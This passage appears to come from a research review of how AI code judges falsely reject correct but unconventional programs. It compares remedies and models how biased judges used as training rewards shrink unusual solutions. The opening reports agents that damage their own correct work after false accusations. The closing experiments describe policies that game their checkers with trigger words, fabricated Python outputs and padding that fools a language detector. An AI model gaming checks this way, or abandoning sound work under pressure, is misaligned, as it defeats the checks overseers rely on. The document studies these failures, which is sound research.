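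Sending a false verdict back to the agent that wrote the program carries a similar risk. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) let agents reach a correct result and then falsely blamed that work for a later problem. The agents could not check the accusation. Across 14 models, they damaged the correct work in up to 60% of runs, and stronger models often did so after finding evidence that the work was sound. The tasks covered more than programming, and the accusations came from people, files and other sources, not from a judge's verdict on code. Unlike the agents in the study, an agent whose code is falsely rejected can often check the verdict by running the program on the input that the judge named.

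## Which changes to a judge reduce false rejection?

False rejection fell sharply in several models when the judge had to reason before giving its verdict. It also fell when a program ran the judge's proposed fix alongside the original code. Both changes helped most with judges that had rejected a lot of correct code, and both sometimes let extra bugs through. Nobody appears to have tried any remedy on code that uses unexpected algorithms. The only remedy tested on code with altered style, asking the judge to write test cases first, made false rejection worse.

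| Change | Judge | False rejection | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason and trace before the verdict (Mahmud) | GPT-4.1 | 58.8% → 19.3% | 1.8% → 8.8% |
| Majority of five answers (Mahmud) | GPT-5.4 | 28.9% → 29.8% | 3.5% → 3.5% |
| Fix-guided filter (Farrag) | Six judges | 12.5% → 8.6% | 0.8% → 1.2% |
| Outputs of printed examples (Farrag) | Six judges | 16.0% → 14.4% | 0.8% → about 0.3% |
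| Test cases written by the judge (Moon and colleagues) | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.3% → 36.2% | 36.5% → 30.3% |

### Reasoning before the verdict

A judge that gives its verdict first can't use the reasoning it writes afterwards to reach that verdict. Mahmud found 15 answers in which a judge gave one verdict and then gave reasons for the opposite one. For example, Gemma 4 31B accepted a module and then wrote that it computes XOR where the specification requires XNOR. When the judges had to give the reason first, they got all 15 right.

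The improved prompt made two changes. It moved the reason ahead of the verdict, and it told the judge to trace the module step by step. To separate them, Mahmud tried each change alone on the three models that had gained most from the pair. For two of these models, the rates of false rejection and false acceptance were:

| | GPT-4.1: rejection / acceptance | GPT-4.1 mini: rejection / acceptance |
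|---|---|---|
| Verdict, then short reason | 58.8% / 1.8% | 53.5% / 2.6% |
| Verdict, then trace | 61.4% / 3.5% | 58.8% / 3.5% |
| Short reason, then verdict | 33.3% / 10.5% | 23.7% / 13.2% |
| Trace, then verdict | 19.3% / 8.8% | 18.4% / 14.0% |

Averaged over these two models and Gemma, asking for the reason before the verdict raised accuracy by 7.9 percentage points. Asking for a trace after the verdict lowered it by 1.3 points. Making both changes raised accuracy by 13.2 points, so tracing helps, but only when it comes before the verdict.

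Both GPT models also missed more bugs. GPT-4.1 mini accepted 3 of the 114 buggy modules with the old prompt and 16 with the new one. Its discrimination (d′) rose only from 1.85 to 1.98, so the judge mostly became more lenient. Gemma's d′ rose from 2.10 to 2.81 because it rejected far fewer correct modules without accepting more buggy ones. These d′ values are rough, since each depends on a handful of accepted bugs. Llama 3.3 70B gained almost nothing, because its false rejection rate fell from 41.2% to 28.9% but its false acceptance rate rose from 26.3% to 36.0%.

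Judges that already wrote long answers changed little. Claude Haiku 5.5 made six errors in 228 verdicts with either prompt.

Every module in this experiment was conventional. Reasoning first may not stop style from affecting a judge's verdicts, because the judges in the study by Moon and colleagues also reasoned first, and random names and misleading comments still swayed them. A trace is also limited evidence for an unexpected algorithm. It can show that the Josephus formula works for one n, but a judge may still need an explanation of why it works for every n.

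### Asking again, or asking other models

Mahmud had Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.4 judge every module five times, with some randomness, and took the majority verdict. Accuracy did not improve for any of the three judges and fell by up to 1.3 points. The judges gave the same verdict all five times for 93% to 94% of the modules, so voting could change few verdicts.

A majority vote helps only when the judge's usual answer is right. If a judge rejects a certain correct program 80% of the time, the majority of five independent answers will reject it 94% of the time. In Farrag's data, the judge reversed about one in six rejections of correct programs on a second try. A team could therefore count a rejection only if the judge repeats it every time, but Farrag notes that rules based on repeated sampling have not been tested.

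A majority vote among different models can cancel out errors that they don't share. The best trio in Mahmud's data was Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and gpt-oss-120b. It rejected 2.6% of the correct modules and accepted 0.9% of the buggy ones, but Mahmud picked it after seeing the results. When Mahmud chose trios on one part of the data and tested them on the rest, accuracy was 97.4%, the same as Haiku's alone.

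Another rule counts a rejection only if two judges agree on it. With Haiku and Gemini 3.1 Pro, this left one false rejection among 114 correct modules. The rejected module must be the one that contradicts its specification. The pair accepted four buggy modules, the same number as Haiku alone, though the set is small.

Using several judges would not correct a mistake that they all make. If every model is biased toward solving the Josephus problem by simulation, two or three judges may be as likely as a single judge to reject a solution that uses the formula.

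### The fix-guided filter

Jin and Chen proposed using the judge's own repair as a test of its verdict. Their fix-guided filter works as follows:

1. The judge reviews the program with the explain-and-fix prompt. If it accepts the program, the verdict stands.
2. If it rejects the program, the filter extracts the repaired version from its answer.
3. A language model writes extra test inputs that the requirement allows.
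4. The filter runs the original and the repaired version on the benchmark's tests and on the extra inputs, and decides by comparing them.

| Original program | Repaired program | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs | Accept |
| Passes | Fails | Accept |
| Passes | Passes, with different outputs | Reject |
| Fails | Passes | Reject |
| Fails | Fails | Judge again, up to twice, with the failed tests in view; if unresolved, reject |

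Suppose a judge applies C's precedence rule to the one-line power-of-two function and "repairs" it by adding brackets. The two versions return the same result for every input, so the filter overturns the rejection. The filter would also overturn a rejection if the judge's repair replaced the Josephus formula with a simulation. The filter compares only what the programs compute, so in principle it suits unusual code well.

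The filter can also make errors that matter for unusual code. If a judge rightly rejects the version that uses `math.log2` and supplies the bit test as the repair, the two agree on all small numbers, so the filter will accept the faulty program unless the extra inputs include a very large number. If a task allows several correct answers, the original and the repair may return different ones, in which case the false rejection stands.

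In Jin and Chen's experiment, the filter cut average false rejection from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. Average false acceptance rose by two percentage points on QuixBugs and by less than one on the other two benchmarks. However, the filter used the benchmarks' own tests, and a team that has good tests could run them on the program without using a judge. The MBPP figures also depend on the assertions that never ran.

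Farrag repeated the experiment with newer judges and working tests. The judges falsely rejected audited Python programs 195 times, and the filter overturned 62 of those rejections. In 39 of these 62 cases the fix behaved identically to the original program, and in the other 23 it failed where the original did not. The filter also accepted 11 buggy programs that the judges had correctly rejected.

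The benefit is smaller partly because of the labels, since many of the rejections that the filter upheld were justified. The filter overturned 30 of the 58 rejections of programs that Farrag had not found defective.

The filter also did not need hidden tests. When Farrag gave it only the examples printed in the requirement, false rejection was again 8.6% and false acceptance 1.2%. Most of the filter's effect came from comparing the two programs on generated inputs, so the method can be used where nobody has written tests.

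### Showing the judge what the code does

Showing judges the outputs of a requirement's printed examples reduced false rejection slightly, but by less than the explain-and-fix prompt increased it. Farrag's six judges rejected 14.4% of the correct programs with the explain-and-fix prompt and the outputs, compared with 10.6% with the verdict-only prompt and no outputs. For Claude Opus 5.5, which Farrag tested separately, false rejection rose by 2.4 points, although some of its answers came through a different client.

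Better evidence can have a larger effect. Farrag cites an experiment by Guo and colleagues in which official test results replaced an unchecked summary of the code. Five of six judges then rejected fewer acceptable patches, and two judged every patch correctly. Farrag also cites a 2026 study by Zhan and colleagues, which found that simply telling two judges that all tests had passed made no significant difference.

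A judge can also invent its own test cases. Moon and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash write some and work through them in text, without running anything. This is the one remedy with results on altered code:

| Version of the Python program | Correct accepted, ordinary prompt | Correct accepted, with test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 79.7% | 63.8% |
| Random variable names | 84.3% | 69.5% |
| One unused function | 81.6% | 67.8% |
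| Comments that misdescribe it | 68.8% | 60.5% |

When the judge had to work through test cases, misleading comments lowered its acceptance of correct programs by 3.3 points instead of 10.8. But it accepted fewer correct programs than under the ordinary prompt in every version of the code, including the one with misleading comments. On unaltered code, its ability to tell correct programs from incorrect ones (d′) fell from about 1.18 to 0.87. This is plausible if faulty tracing causes many false rejections, because each test case gives the judge another calculation to get wrong.

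Running the tests keeps a judge from making errors when tracing the code, but the judge can still be wrong about what the program should return. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 build three small services, such as a room-booking system, five times each. All 15 programs passed the hidden tests. A second copy of the model wrote tests from the specification before seeing the code, then added more after reading it. If any failing test blocked a release, these tests would have blocked 14 of the 15 correct programs.

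Much of the problem came from a fault in the researchers' test runner, which called every test without arguments and so failed those that needed some. After they fixed it, the tests still blocked 8 of the 15, although only 0.7% of the tests contradicted the reference program. One wrong test is enough to block a release, and a suite of 100 tests, each with a 0.7% chance of being wrong, has about a 50% chance of containing at least one. Some of the objectionable tests required behaviour that the specification left open, such as accepting passwords with unencodable characters.

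Once the test runner worked, tests written by GPT-5.5 rejected none of the correct programs. But they caught only 87% of planted faults, compared with 96% for Sonnet's tests, so choosing between the two models meant trading false rejections against missed faults.

Verifiers that a model writes at a higher effort setting may not reject fewer correct solutions. Yin and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra write verifiers for 222 tasks at low and high effort. The low-effort verifiers accepted every correct solution for 131 tasks and no correct solutions for 69. The high-effort verifiers did so for 132 and 71 tasks, respectively.

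### Requiring an input that fails

Jin and Chen suggest that judges should have to cite the part of the requirement that the program violates and give an input on which it fails. They did not test this rule.

If a judge had to support its objection with an example input, running the code on that input would expose the mistake when the judge misapplies C's precedence rule to the power-of-two function. This would work even if the judge didn't understand or like the bit test.

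The rule would let a bug through when a judge correctly suspects it but can't find an input that reveals it. For example, a judge that tried only small numbers on the `math.log2` version would find no such input. Mahmud's check of the judges' explanations gives a rough idea of how many detections would be lost. If a rejection of a buggy module counted only when the judge named the real fault, GPT-4.1's detections would fall from 112 to 103 and Llama's from 84 to 47. Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro would lose none. But naming a fault is easier than giving an input that triggers it, so the actual losses could be higher.

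A judge can also pair a valid input with the wrong expected output. To address this, Sion and April let the model that wrote the program dispute a failing test that contradicted the specification. In one case, the model correctly traced the failures to the faulty test runner and left its code unchanged. None of the programs became incorrect in the process.

*Beyond the Verdict* (2026) trains a judge to decide whether a program is correct and to find an input that exposes any fault. The judge can run code in a sandbox but never sees the official tests or the reference solution. It submits a verdict, a written diagnosis and a short program that prints one test input. An outside system runs the candidate program on the official tests and privately checks whether the submitted input exposes a fault. These checks determine the training reward. The method doesn't score the diagnosis directly, because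 a working counterexample proves that the program fails but doesn't prove every claim about the cause.

*Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) trains a model to search for an input on which two candidate programs give different outputs. This could help when one candidate is unconventional and the other conventional. If a task has only one correct output per input, a difference means that at least one program is wrong. It doesn't show which, so a judge that always sided with the conventional program would reintroduce the bias against unconventional code.

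Even when nobody can run the code, a system can check parts of the judge's argument. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) tests the claims in a model's explanation with static analysis, which derives facts about a program from its text. This could catch a judge that describes a statement the code doesn't contain, but the method still produces both false positives and false negatives. *Agentic Interpretation* (2026) uses fixed rules, rather than the model, to decide when the evidence gathered is enough for a verdict.

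Checking code against strict rules can still lead to rejecting correct but unusual solutions. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) describes Astrogator, which checks whether a program for configuring computers meets a formal statement of its task. It accepted 277 of 334 correct programs (82.9%) and rejected 856 of 926 wrong ones (92.4%). It rejected some of the correct programs because its knowledge base listed only one acceptable value where others would also have worked.

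### Letting the judge abstain

An uncertain judge could decline to give a verdict, leaving someone to run the program or read it. Offering this option achieved nothing in Mahmud's main experiment because the judges almost never took it. Their stated confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right. Gemma 4 31B reported full confidence on 224 of 228 modules and was wrong about a fifth of them.

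Disagreement between models is a better signal. Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same verdict on 219 of the 228 modules, and 217 of those verdicts matched the labels. One of the two mismatches was the reference module that contradicts its specification. Only the nine modules on which the models disagreed would have needed a simulation.

If judges disagree more often about unusual code, more of it will go to simulation. The programmers who wrote it will wait longer, but they will get a fair decision. Without simulation or human review, abstaining on a correct program has much the same effect as rejecting it.

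### Rewriting the code into a standard form

If style influences a judge, a tool could remove stylistic differences before the judge sees the code. Nobody appears to have measured the effect of this on correctness verdicts, but *Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026) tested it on judges that chose the better of two solutions. The tool deletes comments and type hints, gives local variables and parameters neutral names, and reformats the program in a uniform layout. The same share of programs passed the tests after these changes, and Claude Haiku 4.5 no longer favoured its own solutions.

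A simple trained classifier could still tell which model had written most of the standardised programs, so plenty of individual style survived. The obfuscated power-of-two function shows why. After this treatment it might read:

```python
def is_power_of_two(v0):
    v1 = v0 ^ ~-v0
    return [False, v1 + 1 == v0 << 1][v0 > 0]
```

The misleading shopping terms are gone, which should help, but `~-v0` and the two-element list are as puzzling as before. The Josephus solution would also still be a formula after the tool ran.

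Standardising code can make it harder to judge. Python's built-in function for turning a parsed program back into text, `ast.unparse`, omits optional brackets. It would print the bit test as `v0 > 0 and v0 & v0 - 1 == 0`, even if the programmer had written every bracket, which could lead the judge to make the mistake about precedence. Deleting comments removes the misleading ones that caused many false rejections in the study by Moon and colleagues. But it would also delete a comment explaining why the Josephus formula works, and the judge may need that explanation.

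The rewrite can also introduce bugs. An early version of Barkhordar and Thapa's tool broke imports inside functions. Renaming a parameter breaks any call that uses its name, such as `is_power_of_two(n=8)`. A language model could translate an unexpected algorithm into a familiar one, which fixed rules can't do, but it might also fix a bug in the process. If it turned the `math.log2` version into the bit test, the judge would correctly accept the rewrite while the program in use remained wrong. Running both versions on many inputs would reduce this risk.

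Outside programming, rewriting answers in a standard form before judging them has had mixed results. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) took 72 human-written maths solutions that a judge had badly misscored and rewrote them in a standard format without changing their logic. The judge still badly misscored 88.9% of them, which suggests that the reasoning had caused more trouble than its presentation. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) had more success with syllogisms, short arguments that models tend to judge by whether the conclusion sounds true. Putting them into standard syllogistic notation greatly reduced this bias. Fully symbolic logic worked less well overall because it was harder for the models to parse. For code, too, the best standard form may be the one a judge reads most easily, even if it is not the most uniform.

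### Training judges on varied solutions

Training a judge on many correct solutions to the same task might make it less biased toward the usual one. No published study seems to have tested this by measuring both false rejection and false acceptance of unusual code. The nearest studies use behaviour-preserving rewrites, which vary the style of a program but not its algorithm.

*On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) used probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a program is correct. Adding rewritten versions of buggy programs to the probes' training data changed benchmark accuracy by at most 3.4 points for any model. The probes were weak, reaching at most 60.7% accuracy in these tests, so a stronger judge might respond differently.

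Training on rewritten code has made other kinds of model more robust. *SemRep* (2026) reports this for a model that edits code. *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations* (2026) reports it for small models that classify programs, but tested them only on new combinations of the same six kinds of rewrite used in training. A judge trained this way might learn to ignore renamed variables but still reject correct code that contains a flattened loop.

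A judge could also learn to accept any unusual program if all the unusual programs in its training data are correct. *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (2026) found that rewriting programs made models worse both at recognising equivalent programs and at telling different ones apart. It proposes training models to group a program with its rewrites and separate it from programs that behave differently, then testing them on kinds of rewrite left out of the training. For a judge, that would mean including wrong programs in every unusual form and keeping some algorithms back for the test. With the Josephus problem, a researcher could train the judge on correct and faulty simulations and recursive solutions, then test whether it accepts the formula and rejects a version of the formula that is off by one.

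## What does theory predict when such a judge supplies the training reward?

When a judge supplies the training reward, a false rejection affects what the model writes next, as well as the program being judged. Theory predicts that random errors mostly slow training down. If the errors depend on style, the model should gradually stop writing in the style the judge rejects. It may then get worse with training on tasks it can solve only in that style.

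The prediction about random errors comes from Rad and colleagues. The predictions about style come from a simple extension of their analysis, worked through below with invented numbers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, notes that the published theory does not yet cover errors that depend on the response and that a model can learn to exploit.

### How a verdict changes the policy

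Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common method of training with yes-or-no rewards. Each update has four steps:

1. The policy writes a group of programs for the same task, say eight.
2. The judge gives each program a reward of 1 if it accepts it and 0 if it rejects it.
3. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives each program's advantage.
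4. GRPO adjusts the model so that programs with a positive advantage become more likely and programs with a negative advantage become less likely.

If the judge accepts six of the eight programs, the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each accepted program has an advantage of +0.58 and each rejected one has −1.73. A correct program that the judge rejects gets −1.73, the same as a rejected incorrect program, and the policy becomes less likely to write it again.

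If all eight programs get the same verdict, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. A judge therefore discourages unusual code if it accepts the halving loop and rejects the bit test, but not if it rejects everything.

### Random errors change the speed of learning

Rad and colleagues group the policy's possible answers to a task into modes, which are recurring ways of solving it. For the power-of-two task, the loop could be one mode and the bit test another. They assume the judge is equally likely to reject any correct program, whatever its mode, and equally likely to accept any wrong one.

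On average, a correct program then earns a higher reward than a wrong one by an amount equal to Youden's J. Let p be the share of the policy's programs that are wrong. With one correct mode and one wrong mode, p changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p<sup>2</sup>(1 − p)<sup>2</sup>

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is positive, wrong code dies out. If J is negative, wrong code takes over, and if J is zero, there is no systematic change. Adding more modes alters the speed but not the direction.

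A judge that rejects half of all correct programs and accepts no wrong ones has a J of 0.5. Given enough time, it should train the policy to the same final accuracy as a perfect judge, though Rad and colleagues estimate that this takes roughly twice as many steps. Gupta and Joshi point out that the signal is exactly proportional to J only if the method does not divide by the standard deviation.

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. They checked each program with unit tests and flipped some of the results at random to imitate a faulty judge. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps per run. The table shows the share of 594 other problems that the model solved on its first attempt after training. Before training, it solved about 12.8%.

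| J | False rejection | False acceptance | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 10% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.16% |

The direction of change matches the theory, and the model lost nearly all of its ability even when J was only slightly negative. Training stopped after two passes through the data, when the runs with noisy judges were still behind, so the experiment doesn't show that noisy and perfect judges lead to the same final accuracy.

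The two judges with a J of 0.3 gave different results, and σ may explain why. When 12.8% of programs are correct, a judge that rejects 70% of them and accepts no wrong ones accepts about 4% of all programs. Its rewards vary little, so σ is 0.19 and J/σ is about 1.6. The judge that accepts every correct program and 70% of wrong ones accepts 74% of all programs, so σ is 0.44 and J/σ is about 0.7. If every problem were as hard as the average one, learning would start more than twice as fast with the judge that makes only false rejections.

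Late in training the advantage reverses. The share of wrong code eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time, if the judge makes false rejections, and in proportion to 1/t<sup>2</sup> if it makes none.

### Even a fair judge favours the commonest solution

Suppose the judge accepts the loop and the bit test equally often. Each accepted program makes the policy more likely to use the same approach again. If the policy writes the loop more often at first, training reinforces the loop more often, so it becomes even more common. Rad and colleagues prove that, in their model of GRPO, the correct approach that starts out most common eventually displaces all the other correct ones.

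Their equations also show how much variety is lost as wrong code becomes rarer. Suppose half of the policy's programs are wrong at first, all in a single mode, and the bit test makes up 10% of the correct ones. By the time wrong code has fallen to 1% of the total, the bit test makes up only 1.2% of correct code. This figure is the same for any positive J, because random errors slow both declines equally.

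Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, reach a similar conclusion with a simpler model, in which the policy chooses directly among outcomes. If outcomes i and j have probabilities p<sub>i</sub> and p<sub>j</sub> and advantages A<sub>i</sub> and A<sub>j</sub>, the logarithm of the ratio p<sub>i</sub>/p<sub>j</sub> changes at the rate

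p<sub>i</sub>A<sub>i</sub> − p<sub>j</sub>A<sub>j</sub>

If both outcomes have equal, positive advantages, the more common one gains more probability. In one test, GRPO trained a policy on a grid with four equally rewarding regions, and the policy learned to head mostly for one of them.

Therefore, the fact that a policy writes less unconventional code after training does not prove that the judge is biased. To detect bias, a researcher would have to compare the policy with one trained by a fair judge from the same starting point.

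### What changes when acceptance depends on style

The result for random errors holds only if the errors are independent of one another and of the program's style. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) tested the first condition on groups of eight answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, it found that a rule-based checker's errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53, whereas independent errors would have a correlation of 0. Part of this correlation may reflect the difficulty of the question, which is the same for every answer in a group.

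Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave checkers systematic errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. Another difference, they point out, is that the rate of a random error stays constant during training, but the rate of a systematic error can change as the policy learns to trigger or avoid it.

The following derivation, which is not a published result, illustrates what this could mean for unconventional code. Suppose a policy's programs for a task fall into three modes with shares c (conventional and correct), u (unconventional and correct) and w (wrong). The judge accepts them at fixed rates a<sub>c</sub>, a<sub>u</sub> and a<sub>w</sub>.

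The replicator equation, a standard model of natural selection, makes each mode grow by its acceptance rate minus the average:

dc/dt = c(a<sub>c</sub> − ā)

du/dt = u(a<sub>u</sub> − ā)

dw/dt = w(a<sub>w</sub> − ā)

Here ā is the average acceptance rate, ca<sub>c</sub> + ua<sub>u</sub> + wa<sub>w</sub>. To find how the ratio of unconventional to conventional correct code changes, subtract the growth rate of c from that of u. The average cancels:

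d/dt ln(u/c) = (a<sub>u</sub> − ā) − (a<sub>c</sub> − ā) = a<sub>u</sub> − a<sub>c</sub>

If the judge accepts conventional code more often, the ratio therefore shrinks exponentially:

u/c = (u/c at the start) × e<sup>−(a<sub>c</sub> − a<sub>u</sub>)t</sup>

Under this equation, two modes with equal acceptance rates keep their ratio, as Rad and colleagues also note. Any change in the ratio must come from the judge's bias, not from the advantage GRPO gives to common solutions.

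### The same J with two different outcomes

A hypothetical judge accepts 95% of conventional correct programs, 30% of unconventional correct ones and 40% of wrong ones. If 90% of the correct programs are conventional, it accepts 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 88.5% of correct code. J is then 0.885 − 0.40 = 0.485, and theory would predict successful training if the errors were random.

First suppose that the policy can solve every task in both styles and that half of its programs are wrong at the start. The unit of time is arbitrary. The last column shows the judge's false rejection rate on the policy's own programs at each time.

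| Time | Conventional correct | Unconventional correct | Wrong | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.0% | 5.0% | 50.0% | 11.5% |
| 2 | 71.4% | 2.2% | 26.4% | 6.9% |
| 5 | 93.0% | 0.4% | 6.6% | 5.3% |
| 10 | 99.5% | 0.02% | 0.5% | 5.0% |

Accuracy rises to almost 100%, but unconventional code falls from one in ten correct programs to about one in 6,000. Although the judge is as biased as before, its false rejection rate drops by more than half because the policy has stopped writing most of the programs that the judge misjudges. Anyone who tracked only accuracy and the false rejection rate would miss the loss of unconventional code.

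Now suppose that the two styles belong to different tasks. On 90 of 100 tasks, all the policy's correct solutions are conventional, and on the other ten they are all unconventional. The policy again starts out wrong half the time on every task. The overall J is still 0.485, but it is 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55 on the 90 tasks and 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10 on the ten. The share of correct programs changes as follows:

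| Time | 90 conventional tasks | Ten unconventional tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 94.0% | 37.8% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 26.9% | 92.3% |
| 20 | 100.0% | 11.9% | 91.2% |
| 50 | 100.0% | 0.7% | 90.1% |

On the ten tasks, a wrong program is more likely to earn a reward than a correct one, so the policy learns to write wrong code. This is hard to see in overall accuracy at first because the policy improves quickly on the other 90 tasks. Accuracy peaks at about 92% and then falls towards 90%.

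### How biased would a judge have to be?

Wrong code earns more reward on average than correct code on a task when the judge's false rejection rate for correct solutions and its false acceptance rate for wrong ones add up to more than 100%. The judges in Farrag's study accepted about 1% of buggy short functions, so they would have to reject about 99% of correct but unconventional solutions for wrong code to earn more.

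The threshold is much lower when bugs are hard to spot. In the study by Shen and colleagues, Claude Haiku 5.5 accepted 51% to 78% of the wrong Django patches. At those rates, J would become negative once the judge rejected somewhere between 22% and 49% of correct unconventional patches. But a policy in training would also write obviously broken code, which the judge would catch more often, so the real threshold would probably be higher.

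Training can reduce the ratio of unconventional to conventional code even when the judge is much less biased. If a judge accepts 95% of conventional and 90% of unconventional correct programs, the ratio still shrinks, but at one-thirteenth of the rate in the example. Whether this matters depends on how long training lasts.

### Can training preserve the unconventional solutions?

Many training runs penalize the model for moving away from its starting version, with the distance measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives a formula for the best policy under such a penalty. The probability that policy assigns to each action is proportional to the starting probability times e<sup>V/β</sup>, where V is the action's expected reward and β is the strength of the penalty.

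With acceptance rates as the expected rewards, this is the same as stopping the replicator equation at time 1/β, so the first table above also shows the effect of the penalty. With β = 0.5, the policy ends up where it was at time 2, with unconventional code at 2.2% but 26.4% of programs still wrong. With β = 0.1, it ends up where it was at time 10, with almost no wrong code or unconventional code.

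This helps explain why papers disagree about whether the penalty works. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes that it prevents collapse, because every action keeps some probability. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) argues that neither of the two usual forms of the penalty preserves a variety of strategies. A solution that appears in one program in 6,000 still has some probability, but the policy has lost it for most practical purposes. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that when the penalty is weak and the model cannot represent the ideal distribution, even a small advantage in acceptance can outweigh closeness to the starting model.

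When J is negative, a penalty limits the policy's loss of accuracy but doesn't prevent it. Rad and colleagues show that the policy then settles at an accuracy below where it started but above zero.

Sinha and colleagues propose changing the reward instead. Their method divides each reward by the outcome's share of the group, which removes the advantage of being common. The policy can then settle on shares proportional to the rewards, and in the grid test it reached all four regions. But in the example with three modes, it would settle at 58% conventional correct, 18% unconventional correct and 24% wrong, because the judge rewards wrong code too. The method would also need a way to decide which programs count as the same solution.

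Replacing the judge may come too late to restore unconventional code. Suppose a perfect judge takes over at time 10. On tasks that the policy can solve in both styles, the new judge accepts both equally, so under the replicator equation unconventional code stays at one in 6,000 correct programs. Only about one in 750 groups of eight programs would contain an unconventional solution to reward. On the ten tasks with only unconventional solutions, 26.9% of the policy's programs are still correct at time 10, so the policy could recover quickly. If the replacement came at time 50, only about one group in 19 on those tasks would contain a correct program. Reward cannot restore a mode once its probability reaches zero.

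### How the example simplifies training

GRPO does not follow the replicator equation exactly. It divides rewards by their standard deviation, which changes how quickly one mode gains on another but not which one gains. It also gives common modes an extra advantage. In the example, the judge accepts unconventional code least often and conventional code most often, so GRPO would also move the policy from unconventional towards conventional code at every stage. Unconventional code would not decline exponentially, though, because GRPO adjusts a mode less as it becomes rarer.

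With a less biased judge, the advantage of common modes can temporarily outweigh the bias. Suppose that 40% of the policy's programs for a task are unconventional and correct, 10% are conventional and correct, and 50% are wrong, and that the judge accepts 70%, 95% and 1% of these, respectively. The average acceptance rate is 38%. Without the division by the standard deviation, the formula from Sinha and colleagues gives 0.4 × 0.32 − 0.1 × 0.57 = +0.07 for the rate at which the ratio of unconventional to conventional code changes. The ratio therefore rises at first, even though the judge is biased against unconventional code.

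The example also uses one acceptance rate for all wrong programs. If the judge is biased toward conventional code whether or not it works, it will accept wrong conventional programs more often than wrong unconventional ones. This would lower J further on the ten tasks whenever the wrong programs are mostly conventional.

Finally, the example treats every task separately, but a real policy uses the same parameters for all of them. Training on the 90 conventional tasks could improve the policy's general programming ability and help it with the other ten. It could also teach the policy to avoid bit tricks and closed formulas, even on tasks where nothing else works.

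## What have training experiments with faulty judges shown?

No published experiment appears to have counted how much correct but unconventional code a policy writes before and after training with a biased judge. The best-controlled experiment used arithmetic. Its policies mostly recovered when the checker rejected correct answers in a certain format, but did badly when the checker accepted wrong answers for a superficial reason. In training on code, learned scorers have produced better results than tests in some runs and ruined the policy in others. Those experiments measured correctness but not whether unusual solutions became rarer.

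### Rejecting correct answers for their format

Egashira and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these answers exactly, so the researchers could start with a perfect checker, insert one kind of error and measure its effect. Each run lasted 500 steps. The table shows the share of 500 new sums that each trained model got right.

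| The checker's error | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that contain `\[` | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that lack `\[` | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts wrong answers less than 10% off | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts wrong answers that contain "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts wrong answers that contain "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

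Models trained with the perfect checker often used `\[`, which opens a displayed formula in LaTeX, a system for typesetting mathematics. When the checker rejected correct answers containing `\[`, the models stopped using it and then improved almost as much as with the perfect checker. For OLMo, this error did far less harm than random rejection, because a model can't avoid random rejection by changing its format.

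The opposite rule lowered OLMo's score by about nine points. Egashira and colleagues classify false rejections of this kind as a delay, and OLMo might have caught up with more training. But real training runs also have a limited budget, so a long enough delay would leave the model worse when training ends.

In a more extreme test, the checker rejected every answer written in English. At first it rejected nearly all correct answers, but the rate fell quickly as the models learned to avoid the rule. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo kept using English but added repetitive words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both then got better at arithmetic, after a longer delay than with the format rule.

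Qwen's switch would matter to an English-speaking user, but the experiment counted it as a recovery because it scored only the final number. Pass rates would likewise not show the loss of unusual algorithms.

### Accepting wrong answers for a superficial reason

Accepting wrong answers did more lasting damage. When the word "Certainly" guaranteed a reward, the policies learned to begin with it and then mostly solved the sum properly. Once nearly every answer earned a reward, improving further brought almost no extra reward. When the word was "python", they learned to write Python-like code followed by a made-up output, and lost almost all their ability to do the sums.

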